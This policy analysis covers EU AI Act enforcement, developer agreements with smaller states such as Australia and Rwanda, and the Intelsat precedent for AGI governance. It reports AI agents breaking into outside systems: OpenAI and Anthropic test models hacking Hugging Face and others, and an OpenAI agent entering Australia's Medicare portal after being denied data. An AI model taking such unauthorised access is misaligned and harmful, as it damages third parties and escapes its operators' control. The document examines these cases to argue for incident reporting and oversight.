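As an exception, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The provision sets no time limit for such an order. A developer could therefore lose its European sales before arguing about the evidence, much as Anthropic did in June.

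### The maximum fine and the cost of leaving

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is the same whether a company breaks its substantive duties, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model.

For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. That is about 11 days of sales and 1,500 times the largest penalty for one violation of California's law. A comparison with other costs could assume that a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from the EU, and that sales there are a quarter lower while customers wait for a late model.

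| Event | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion |
| New model reaches the EU 30 days late | about $205 million in sales |
| All models off the EU market for 55 days | about $1.5 billion in sales |
| All models off the EU market for a year | $10 billion in sales |

On these assumptions, the developer would be making a poor decision if it left Europe to avoid fines. Even if it had to pay the maximum fine every year, it would do better to stay as long as it kept more than 15 percent of its European revenue as profit.

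A smaller breach could still be tempting. If skipping a test saved the developer the 30-day delay, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying was above roughly 14 percent. The cap is also based on the previous year's revenue, so it is low for a company that is growing fast. If this developer's revenue had been $20 billion the year before, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The power to remove a model from the market does not depend on past revenue, and it probably worries a developer more.

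### The first inquiries

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, 2026. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, described the supervision before August as very cooperative.

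A harder case had already begun over hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic models carried out against Hugging Face and three other organizations during testing. Foo reported on July 31, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

They then handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), who summarizes a Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Under a voluntary pledge, the matter might have ended with the first set of documents. Now a company risks a fine just for refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer.

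Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a test of an unreleased model seems to fit that exclusion. But Article 55 requires providers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, a phrase that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The answer may depend on whether each model was already on the market when it got out. If the exclusion applies, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments outside the Act's reach, even though the harm can spread well beyond the laboratory.

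*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The Commission appears to have issued no fine so far, which is not surprising after four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened a case against X within months but took two years to fine it. At that pace, a fine for the summer's incidents would arrive in 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date.

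The AI Office may also be too small for the work. It had more than 140 staff this year, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Office can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but few people are qualified to test a frontier model, and the Commission has to check those experts' ties to the developers.

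### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law postponed most duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software and medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028. It also added prohibitions and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The amendments did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. If anything, the largest developers now deal more with the AI Office, because it generally supervises a product directly when the product and its underlying model come from the same company or corporate group. The original Act does give providers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with it, but this concession matters less as customers move to newer models.

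### Europe's access to Mythos

The EU has a large market and strong legal powers, but the best models come from foreign companies. The EU's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos shows the extent of those powers.

European institutions wanted the same chance as Anthropic's selected partners to find and fix flaws in their own systems. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in spring 2026, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. At about the same time, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then pointed to the powers coming in August and said the EU would "ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

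Anthropic promised ENISA access to Mythos 5 around June. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA received it in September, three months after the selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that negotiations took five months. By September there was a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

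The powers that took effect in August may have helped ENISA get the model, since it did so less than six weeks later. But Anthropic had made its promise before then, and some of the later delay was probably not its choice, because US export controls had cut off all foreign users in June. An EU order to grant access would not have exempted Anthropic from those controls.

The Act is also a poor tool for this purpose. It lets the Commission examine a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, which is different from letting ENISA use the model every day to protect European hospitals and power grids. The duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model out of Europe may have no obligations to the Commission for that model. Anthropic was in a weaker position than such a developer because it sold Fable 5, the sister model of Mythos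 5, to the general public.

If the Commission had punished a refusal by removing Claude from the European market, Anthropic would have lost a great deal of revenue, but European businesses would have lost Claude and ENISA still would not have had Mythos. The EU can considerably lower a foreign developer's disagreement payoff, but it can do little to raise its own without a comparable model at home or another willing supplier. OpenAI was such a supplier, and by September ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

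The US government can make enforcement even harder. The Trump administration's criticism of EU digital rules grew in 2026, and Tech Policy Press mentions this criticism alongside an €890 million fine that the Commission planned for Google under a separate competition law. The Commission therefore has to consider how both the company and the US government will respond to a fine.

### Do the rules favor large companies?

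Smaller developers object that compliance has fixed costs. A company with thousands of employees can assign a team to risk reports and model documentation, while a start-up has to take people away from building its product. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years.

Defenders reply that the expensive safety duties apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Act also gives small firms that build on those models a right to documentation from the provider and a dedicated channel for reporting a provider that does not comply. This is a good answer for most start-ups, but less so for one that hopes to train its own frontier model.

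The fine is harder to defend in this respect. The cap is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million. A company with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30 percent of it, while Google could be fined at most 3 percent. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to go that far, but a small company has to rely on the Commission's restraint.

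Critics on the other side think the drafters softened the code for the largest developers. The history of the discrimination clause and those companies' greater access to the drafters give this view some support. The best evidence against it is that the final text still includes outside evaluation and incident-reporting deadlines, which developers had mostly avoided in their voluntary pledges, and that Meta rejected the code as too demanding.

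Both criticisms can be partly right, because large companies can afford rules that burden their rivals and still lobby to make those rules lighter. How light the code is in practice depends a good deal on how the AI Office interprets words like "appropriate", which much of the code relies on. The Office also chairs the task force where signatories now discuss how to apply the code.

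## Agreements between AI developers and smaller states

Most countries have much less to bargain with than the European Union, because they host no leading developer and their markets are much smaller. This is true even of some rich countries, such as Australia. It is mostly true of Britain too, because its best-known developer, Google DeepMind, has an American parent company.

Smaller states sign agreements with AI developers, though they can seldom enforce them. In 2026, Australia learned how little its own agreements covered when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal and the company took nearly three months to report it.

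### What smaller states sign

The simplest agreement is a memorandum of understanding about testing models or using them in public services. Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Australia has memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft.

A national access deal is larger and usually involves a package of products for a whole country. OpenAI offers such packages through its OpenAI for Countries program. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht groups them by how much computing power they include. Stargate UAE is at the top, with enough chips for almost any purpose, perhaps even for the Emirati company G42 to train new models. Stargate UK was to have the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, reserved for particular public-sector uses. Other deals only adapt existing software with local partners.

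Data centres are the hardest part of a deal to reverse. "If you buy a datacenter, you're largely stuck with it," Leicht writes. He also warns that the worst deals would sell countries computing infrastructure they cannot run.

A developer can run a national program without a large agreement with that country's government. OpenAI for Australia combines skills training, help for start-ups and a data centre, but OpenAI signed the data-centre memorandum with a private operator, NEXTDC, according to IT Brief Australia. The two companies plan a A$7 billion campus in Western Sydney. w.media's *OpenAI and NextDC unveil AUD 7bn plan for sovereign AI campus* (2025) reported that OpenAI would be the first customer, with an option to use more of the site later. In such announcements, "sovereign" usually means that the computers are in the country, not that the country controls the models.

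### Three memoranda compared

Britain's memorandum with OpenAI covers similar subjects to Anthropic's memorandums with Rwanda (February 2026) and Australia (April 2026). The Australian terms come from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), and the Rwandan terms come from Anthropic's announcement.

| | UK and OpenAI | Rwanda and Anthropic | Australia and Anthropic |
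|---|---|---|---|
| Company's main promises | Share technical information with the AI Security Institute; explore data-centre investment and uses in public services | Give government developers access to Claude, with training and credits; support health and education programs | Hold technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute; follow national expectations for data centres |
| Rules on the state's data | None stated | None announced | None stated |
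| Duration | None stated | Three years | None stated |
| Termination | None stated | None announced | None stated |
| Remedies | None, as it is not legally binding | None announced | None, as it has no legal effect |

Rwanda got the most concrete promises, since a ministry can count credits and training sessions. Rwanda may also end up the most dependent, because when the three years are over, it will have staff and programs that rely on Claude and will have to accept Anthropic's price or start again with another product.

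Most of the Australian text commits Anthropic to very little. The company "welcomes opportunities" to discuss energy planning and will "explore opportunities" to expand in the country. Its firmest promise is to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. The government had consulted Anthropic while writing those expectations and published them nine days before the signing. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* goes into more detail on safety research, but there too the parties only "intend to cooperate".

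In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) went further than the memorandum, calling work with Australia's AI Safety Institute a central commitment and promising to share its findings on emerging risks and take part in safety evaluations. Australia could not sue over these promises either, but they are specific enough for critics to cite.

The missing rules on data matter most where an agreement covers health care. Later contracts may well add them, but by then a ministry may have announced the project and be reluctant to abandon it over a data clause.

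### Why sign something unenforceable?

Australia's reasons are unusually clear because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released the brief it wrote for ministers before they met Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Officials wanted Anthropic to invest in Australia and hoped the memorandum would show other leading AI companies that the country was a good place to invest. They described the memorandum as a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate detailed arrangements on safety or public services.

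The weak wording also protected Australia. The government promised Anthropic no advantage in procurement, grants or regulation, and could still sign agreements with the company's competitors. A binding agreement would probably have required the government to give something in return.

A memorandum can be worth signing even if the company will probably do little. Suppose signing takes ministry staff time worth 1 unit and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a project worth 30 units. The expected benefit is 3 units, so the ministry should sign.

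Fear of losing access is another reason. The British think tank Chatham House observes that many developing countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules, and that anxiety about access has made middle powers less willing to regulate strictly. If a government insists on penalties, the company may open its office in a neighboring country instead.

In practice, a memorandum with an AI developer protects a state no better than a voluntary pledge does, but ministers may come to treat it as protection. A government that delays legislation because it has a memorandum gives up the protection that legislation could provide in the meantime.

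### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

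OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On September 10, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

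The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But the agent had also got into three other government systems, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response.

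### Which clause would have helped?

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. If OpenAI learned of the breach on August 12, several deadlines already familiar from other rules would have had these effects:

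| Deadline after discovery | Latest date for notice | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | August 15 | 26 |
| Five days, as in the EU code for serious cybersecurity breaches | August 17 | 24 |
| 15 days, as in California's law for critical safety incidents | August 27 | 14 |

The earlier notice would have been useful even though the agent had finished long before. The agent had found that anyone could run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. OpenAI therefore knew of an unrepaired flaw in a government system for four weeks, during which a criminal could also have found it.

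A duty to monitor agents during training could have saved more time. With same-day detection and a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard by June 22, 80 days before the email. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company has since added monitoring so that staff can step in immediately if a model uses the internet improperly.

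Even a non-binding memorandum could have helped with the last nine days by naming a contact on each side who answers at any hour. A company has little reason to refuse such a clause or later ignore it, since a misdirected warning embarrasses the company too. But the clause would not have solved everything. Australian agencies had designed their procedures for malicious attacks and were unsure whether this incident was something new, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

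None of the published agreements contained these clauses. OpenAI's memorandum with NEXTDC concerned a data centre. Anthropic had signed a memorandum with the government eleven weeks before the breach, but it set no deadline and named no one to call. The same gaps would have existed if the agent had belonged to Anthropic.

### Australia's response

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a quick review. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and at first published only those. The full text, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended considering mandatory reporting with deadlines, along with protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses.

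Ministers went further on November 10, with plans for a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that breach security duties, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to stop harm caused by their models. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

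The deadline will probably be the easiest part to pass, because Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Reporting is also less of a burden for a developer than a dispute with a prime minister.

Bot Mutiny reported that the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for making the people in charge criminally liable because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter. But prosecuting executives who live in California would be slow and would require American cooperation. A regulator that could restrict a company's sales or projects in Australia would have a more practical threat.

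The law would also need to define its scope carefully. A duty that covered only products on sale in Australia would miss an internal agent running on a computer abroad, like the one in the June incident. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether that incident would have broken the proposed rules.

Australia had some warning of the legal gap. After large data breaches at Optus and Medibank in 2022, Services Australia noted in its plans that it had no power to make third parties share information about a breach involving its identity numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That problem concerned companies holding personal data, but it is similar enough to suggest that a general notification law would have been useful well before AI agents were breaking into websites.

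### What smaller states can offer or withhold

Australia offered Anthropic stability and plenty of renewable energy, land and talent. Energy is probably the strongest of these, since developers need a lot of it and, according to the ministerial brief, cheap renewable power was what drew Anthropic to the country. The company has promised to pay its share of the generation and transmission costs its data centres cause.

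A state gains leverage over a developer as a data centre is built. Before construction, the developer can choose another country. Once billions have been spent on a site, the developer cannot move it, and the state can ask for more. Developers foresee this and try to protect themselves, sometimes through treaties that let investors take a state to arbitration.

In Sydney, though, NEXTDC would own the site and OpenAI would be a customer. OpenAI could therefore leave more cheaply than the A$7 billion figure suggests, and NEXTDC, an Australian company, would bear part of any loss from a punitive measure. PM&C recommended encouraging developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" with them. This would help only if their leaving came to harm them more than it harmed Australia.

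A government still has useful leverage before construction because it can refuse permission to build. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the breach brought more scrutiny of data-centre approvals. A government could make approval depend on a 72-hour reporting duty, which it could enforce even before a general law passed.

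Public data can be valuable too, particularly health records that cover a whole population for decades. But a state can sell a copy only once and cannot reliably get it back. It keeps more bargaining power if researchers work with the records on computers the state controls, with permission it can withdraw.

A few states have leverage through chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Cutting off supplies would hurt every developer and the state's own most important company, and would probably provoke the United States, so the threat is too drastic to use in a dispute over a clause in a service contract.

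Britain has gained influence more cheaply by testing models. Skilled staff at its AI Security Institute give developers useful advice before a release, so developers have a reason to share their models even though no British law requires it. Other states could copy this only slowly. According to Chatham House, Britain initially committed £100 million over two years to the institute, a large sum for most governments.

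Competition among suppliers may help more countries than any of these. Leicht argues that developers want lasting deals with governments because their models could otherwise become interchangeable products. A government that knows what it needs is therefore an attractive customer even without much money. It has the most leverage before it picks a supplier, so that is the time to require that its computers can run other companies' models and that it can export its data in a usable form.

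### Negotiating together

Smaller states can also bargain as a group. Suppose five states each bring a developer business worth 2 a year, and each wants it to staff a 24-hour incident desk, which costs 3 a year however many states it serves. If one state threatens to leave over the desk, the developer does better to let it go, since it loses 2 and saves 3. If all five make the threat, the developer would lose 10 to save 3, so it should agree. Two states would be enough, because the developer would lose 4 if both left.

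Joint bargaining works best for protections like this one, which cost about the same for many states as for one. Common reporting rules and shared test results are other examples. It works less well for data centres, because the members compete to host them and a developer could offer one state a data centre in return for leaving the group.

The threat must also be credible. If the states would suffer more than the developer from losing the service and have no other supplier, the developer may wait for them to give in. Leicht suggests that buyers form consortia with specific requests, which at least gives competing suppliers something to bid for.

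Australia began modest cooperation with Britain in May 2026, when they agreed that their institutes would share information about AI risks and how to test models, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Australian institute was still being set up, so it probably had more to learn than to offer. Australia also wants common international standards for reporting safety incidents, as PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review mention. A company could then build one reporting system for many countries, and each country would find it harder to quietly drop the reporting requirement in exchange for investment.

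### Several suppliers or a domestic model?

Some people think a state can manage its dependence by buying from several companies. Others think only domestic capability protects it, because any foreign supplier may leave. Buying from several companies works less well if they are likely to fail at the same time.

Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of stopping service in a given year for its own reasons, and each supplier's home government has a 2 percent chance of ordering all its companies to stop. If these events are independent, the chance that a state loses all its suppliers in a year is:

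| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|
| One American | 6.9% |
| Two American | 2.2% |
| Three American | 2.0% |
| One American and one from another country | 0.5% |

Adding a second American supplier reduces a smaller state's risk considerably, but adding a third makes almost no further difference because the remaining risk comes from the US government. Adding a supplier from another country helps much more. That benefit would be smaller if the supplier ran its models on American cloud services or if its government followed American policy in a crisis.

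Contracts cannot remove this risk, as advocates of domestic capability argue, but few states could afford a frontier developer of their own. Chatham House cites a projection by Altman that training one future model could require $100 billion in capital. A state that paid this would still depend on foreign companies for most of its chips.

A state can build domestic capability more cheaply by keeping an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download and run, on its own computers and employing people who can maintain it. The model will usually be weaker than the best commercial ones, and the state becomes responsible for its security. But no supplier can switch it off remotely, and a government that can manage without a supplier for a few months can negotiate more firmly with that supplier. For most smaller states, using a foreign supplier for everyday work and keeping an open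 model in reserve for essential services seems better than relying on either alone.

### Orders from the developer's home government

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off foreign users of an American model within hours. A smaller state has little influence over such an order and may have done nothing to cause it.

Hosting the computers locally does not solve the problem, because, as Leicht points out, even the "sovereign" packages OpenAI sells need maintenance and a continuing supply of models. A data centre in Sydney or Abu Dhabi could lose both even if the building and the chips stayed in place. Choosing a developer that is less close to the US government does not help much either, because the government can regulate that company's exports too.

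A contract can reduce the damage even though it cannot override the order. It could require the developer to tell the customer at once, ask its government for a licence to continue, refund unused payments and hand over the customer's data in a form another system can read. Developers should find these terms fairly easy to accept, since none requires a company to disobey its own government.

The state could also ask the US government to promise advance notice, perhaps 90 days for hospitals and other essential services. Washington might agree in order to sell more American AI, because foreign buyers already worry about American leverage. But it would probably keep an exception for national security, and the June order was a national security measure. The state would therefore still need its reserve system, and should practice switching a hospital or a benefits office to that system before it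 has to.

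## Intelsat, an international agreement with terms set to be renegotiated

Smaller states that rely on American AI have little say in how it develops. In the early 1960s, the governments of Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had a similar problem with American communications satellites. They bargained for part of the ownership, some of the votes and a promise to renegotiate the terms within a few years. In 1964, they and the United States founded Intelsat, which had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

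### An American lead of unknown value

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched a communications satellite. European countries were several years from launching one on their own rockets, according to a US position paper in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*.

Nobody knew how much the lead would be worth. Satellites had to compete with undersea cables, and engineers had not decided whether to use a few high satellites that stay above the same part of the Earth or many lower ones. COMSAT News (1969) later explained that the first agreements were only interim because the technology was changing too fast to predict.

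The United States could have built a system alone, but Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, gives several reasons why it did not. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, which would mostly have served rich countries. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that reached developing countries. It also needed other governments to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

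In 1962 Congress authorized a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a global satellite system with foreign partners. Telephone and other carriers got half the shares and the public got the other half. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors.

### The interim agreements of 1964

Fifteen countries signed the agreement on August 20, 1964, and the signature took legal effect for eleven of them, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the full text and the list of quotas. A member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat, which represented the United States, had 61 percent, Britain had 8.4 percent, and France and Germany had 6.1 percent each. The Vatican had 0.05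 percent, or about $100,000 of an estimated $200 million in costs.

Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

With 61 percent, Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone. But fourteen important matters, including budgets, user charges and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. Comsat could veto decisions on these matters but needed partners to pass them. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so at least 4 had to come from Europe. Britain, France and Germany could each supply that many, so Europe could block a decision only if all three refused.

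Even then, Europe could not always block a decision for long. If the members were deadlocked after 60 days on certain budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes, the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, Hadshar notes, the members made most decisions unanimously.

New members took their quotas proportionally from everyone else, but all newcomers together could get at most 17 percent. The United States, the strongest member, therefore had the firmest floor in the agreement, since its share could not fall below 83 percent of the original 61 percent, or about 50.6 percent. (Hadshar gives 60.1 percent for the original share, but the treaty's annex has 61.0.)

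Comsat also managed the system, so it proposed the budgets, chose most contractors and signed the contracts. The other members had some protection because contracts above $500,000 needed the approval of Intelsat's governing committee under the 12.5-vote rule. For their work on the system, they could also use inventions developed under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. When bids were comparable, Comsat had to spread the work roughly according to quotas.

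### The promise to renegotiate

The 1964 American position paper warned that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". It predicted that the Europeans would accept Comsat as manager only in return for assurances about the permanent organization.

Comsat wanted to negotiate with each European country separately. The Europeans refused, writing in March 1964 that they were "determined to negotiate in common". Hadshar writes that they had considered threatening to build a rival system but realized their technology was not good enough, so bargaining together was their best alternative.

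The promise they obtained required Intelsat's committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The members would try to have a new agreement in force by January 1, 1970. That agreement had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to contribute to general policy.

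But the promise included neither a lower American vote nor an end to Comsat's management. The interim terms would also stay in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States could gain from delay.

### What the permanent agreements changed

The conference opened on time in February 1969, but the negotiations took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the US delegation from the end of that year, told Seavey in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the breakthrough was a package of compromises from Japan and Australia in May 1970. The new agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late, and Comsat ran the system until then.

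The main terms of the permanent agreement are in the United Nations (1981) treaty series.

| | Interim agreements | Permanent agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of shares | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use of the system |
| US vote | 61% at first, never below about 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | Comsat's votes plus 12.5, or in some cases 8.5 | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
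| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under a six-year contract, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Separate international systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Possible after consultation |

The 40 percent ceiling applied to votes, not ownership. If a member's use entitled it to more than 40 percent of the votes, the other governors on the board divided the excess equally, which helped the smallest members most in proportion to their size.

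The new voting rule probably mattered as much as the ceiling. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States needed another 26.7 percent from at least three other governors to pass a measure, more than twice the support it had needed before. It also lost its absolute veto. All but three governors could pass a measure whatever their share of the votes, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking one.

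In INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Kuwait objected that linking shares to use would give fewer than ten countries control of over two-thirds of the shares. The final agreement partly addressed this by creating an assembly in which each state had one vote, although the board still made most of the commercial decisions. Groups of at least five small members from the same region could also get a seat on the board regardless of their shares.

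### Why the United States gave ground

The promise to renegotiate meant that the members met at a conference at a fixed time, but the United States did not have to accept these terms. The new agreement needed the approval of members with two-thirds of the quotas, and Comsat had more than half. The United States could therefore have kept the interim terms in force for as long as the other members stayed.

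Before 1973, a country that used satellites more than forecast did not automatically get more votes, so growing use of the system had limited direct effect. Growth in membership probably mattered more. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and Washburn thought Comsat's managers saw this growth and accepted that the organization had to change. He had negotiated the deal he was describing, so he may have been generous, but his account fits the American aim of winning over developing countries, which would have been harder if they resented how Intelsat worked.

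The other members still had weak alternatives to Intelsat. They could leave at three months' notice, but until the Ariane rocket arrived in 1979, Europe had no launcher of its own that could carry large communications satellites to high orbit. A declassified memo from around the end of 1968, held in the National Archives, argued that the United States should refuse to launch any communications satellite that conflicted with Intelsat's objectives.

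Europe's plans for its own satellites did help it on one point. The United States wanted a single global system but agreed to allow separate ones, whose owners had to consult Intelsat, which could only make recommendations. This concession later benefited American companies. By 1985 US regulators had approved private competitors to Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead with them even if Intelsat objected.

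The United States also lost less by making these concessions than it would have in 1964. Hadshar argues that the United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of high-orbit satellites, which suited developing countries and the US military. By 1969 Intelsat had made that choice and achieved global coverage. The most likely explanation is that the promise forced a negotiation when the United States already had much of what it wanted and still valued the others' cooperation.

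### Members and outsiders

The United States had kept developing countries out of the 1964 negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Many soon joined on terms that others had written. India, Nigeria and Chile had done so by the end of 1965.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. It ignored or declined American approaches during 1963 but agreed to talks in February 1964. The State Department's legal adviser then recommended waiting until June, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along to minimize "the risks of Soviet participation". The Soviet Union sent an observer to the 1969 conference, according to INTELSAT's *List of Documents* (1969), but founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, and by 1985 the Soviet Union was using Intelsat without being a member.

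Intelsat lost its central position as regional satellites and fiber-optic cables improved. It had to charge everyone the same price for the same service, so competition in rich countries also lowered prices in poor ones. Rich countries gradually lost interest in paying for this, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A small treaty organization called ITSO remains. In 2007 its members approved an amendment to protect their shared orbital positions, and ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) still discussed how to carry it out.

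### The proposal to copy Intelsat for AI

Hadshar's study, written with William MacAskill for the research organization Forethought, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The study argues that Intelsat is a promising design if governments want such a project, but it does not argue that the project is desirable.

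The case is strongest politically, because the United States kept enough control to find Intelsat attractive while its allies got technology and a real say in important decisions. Negotiators also signed the interim agreements quickly, two years after Congress passed the law on Comsat, partly because they started with a small group and postponed the hardest questions.

A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat. The proposal is meant to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Intelsat's rules addressed the much milder danger that one member would run a telephone network for its own benefit.

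Hadshar acknowledges several differences between satellites and AI. Governments did much of the early work on satellites, while private companies lead in AI. Comsat had no established satellite business to defend, but an AI project would have to absorb, hire or restrain companies that earn billions of dollars a quarter. AI also has greater military importance. In 1964 Europeans called an American plan to share the commercial satellites with the US military a "political non-starter", and the 1971 agreement excluded satellites used solely for national security. Separating military from commercial AI would be harder, since a model that is good at fixing software is also good at finding weaknesses to attack.

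### If the leader expects to pull further ahead

In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellite communications to shrink. The United States gave up some later influence, which it expected to lose anyway, in return for control at the start. Hadshar notes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its lead in AI grows.

Satellites did not give the United States a way to dominate the other members, but advanced AI might. A country with much better AI could use it to speed up its own research, strengthen its armed forces and break into other countries' computers. It would then need the others less just when the renegotiation was due.

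Suppose the leader and the other members have 100 to divide and equal bargaining weights. With invented figures, bargaining afresh at different times would give these results:

| Situation | Payoffs without a deal | New settlement |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement | 50 and 10 | 70 and 30 |
| The others have caught up somewhat | 40 and 20 | 60 and 40 |
| The leader has pulled ahead | 80 and 0 | 90 and 10 |

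A promise to renegotiate therefore helps whichever side is gaining strength. If the leader is likely to pull ahead, the others should try to settle the permanent terms at the start.

Intelsat's rule that the old terms last until new ones replace them does not solve this problem, because only the leader could force a change in those terms. If the others have caught up somewhat, they get 30 by staying and only 20 by leaving, so they cannot credibly threaten to leave and the leader can refuse to change anything. If the leader has pulled ahead, it gets 70 by staying and 80 by leaving, so it can demand better terms.

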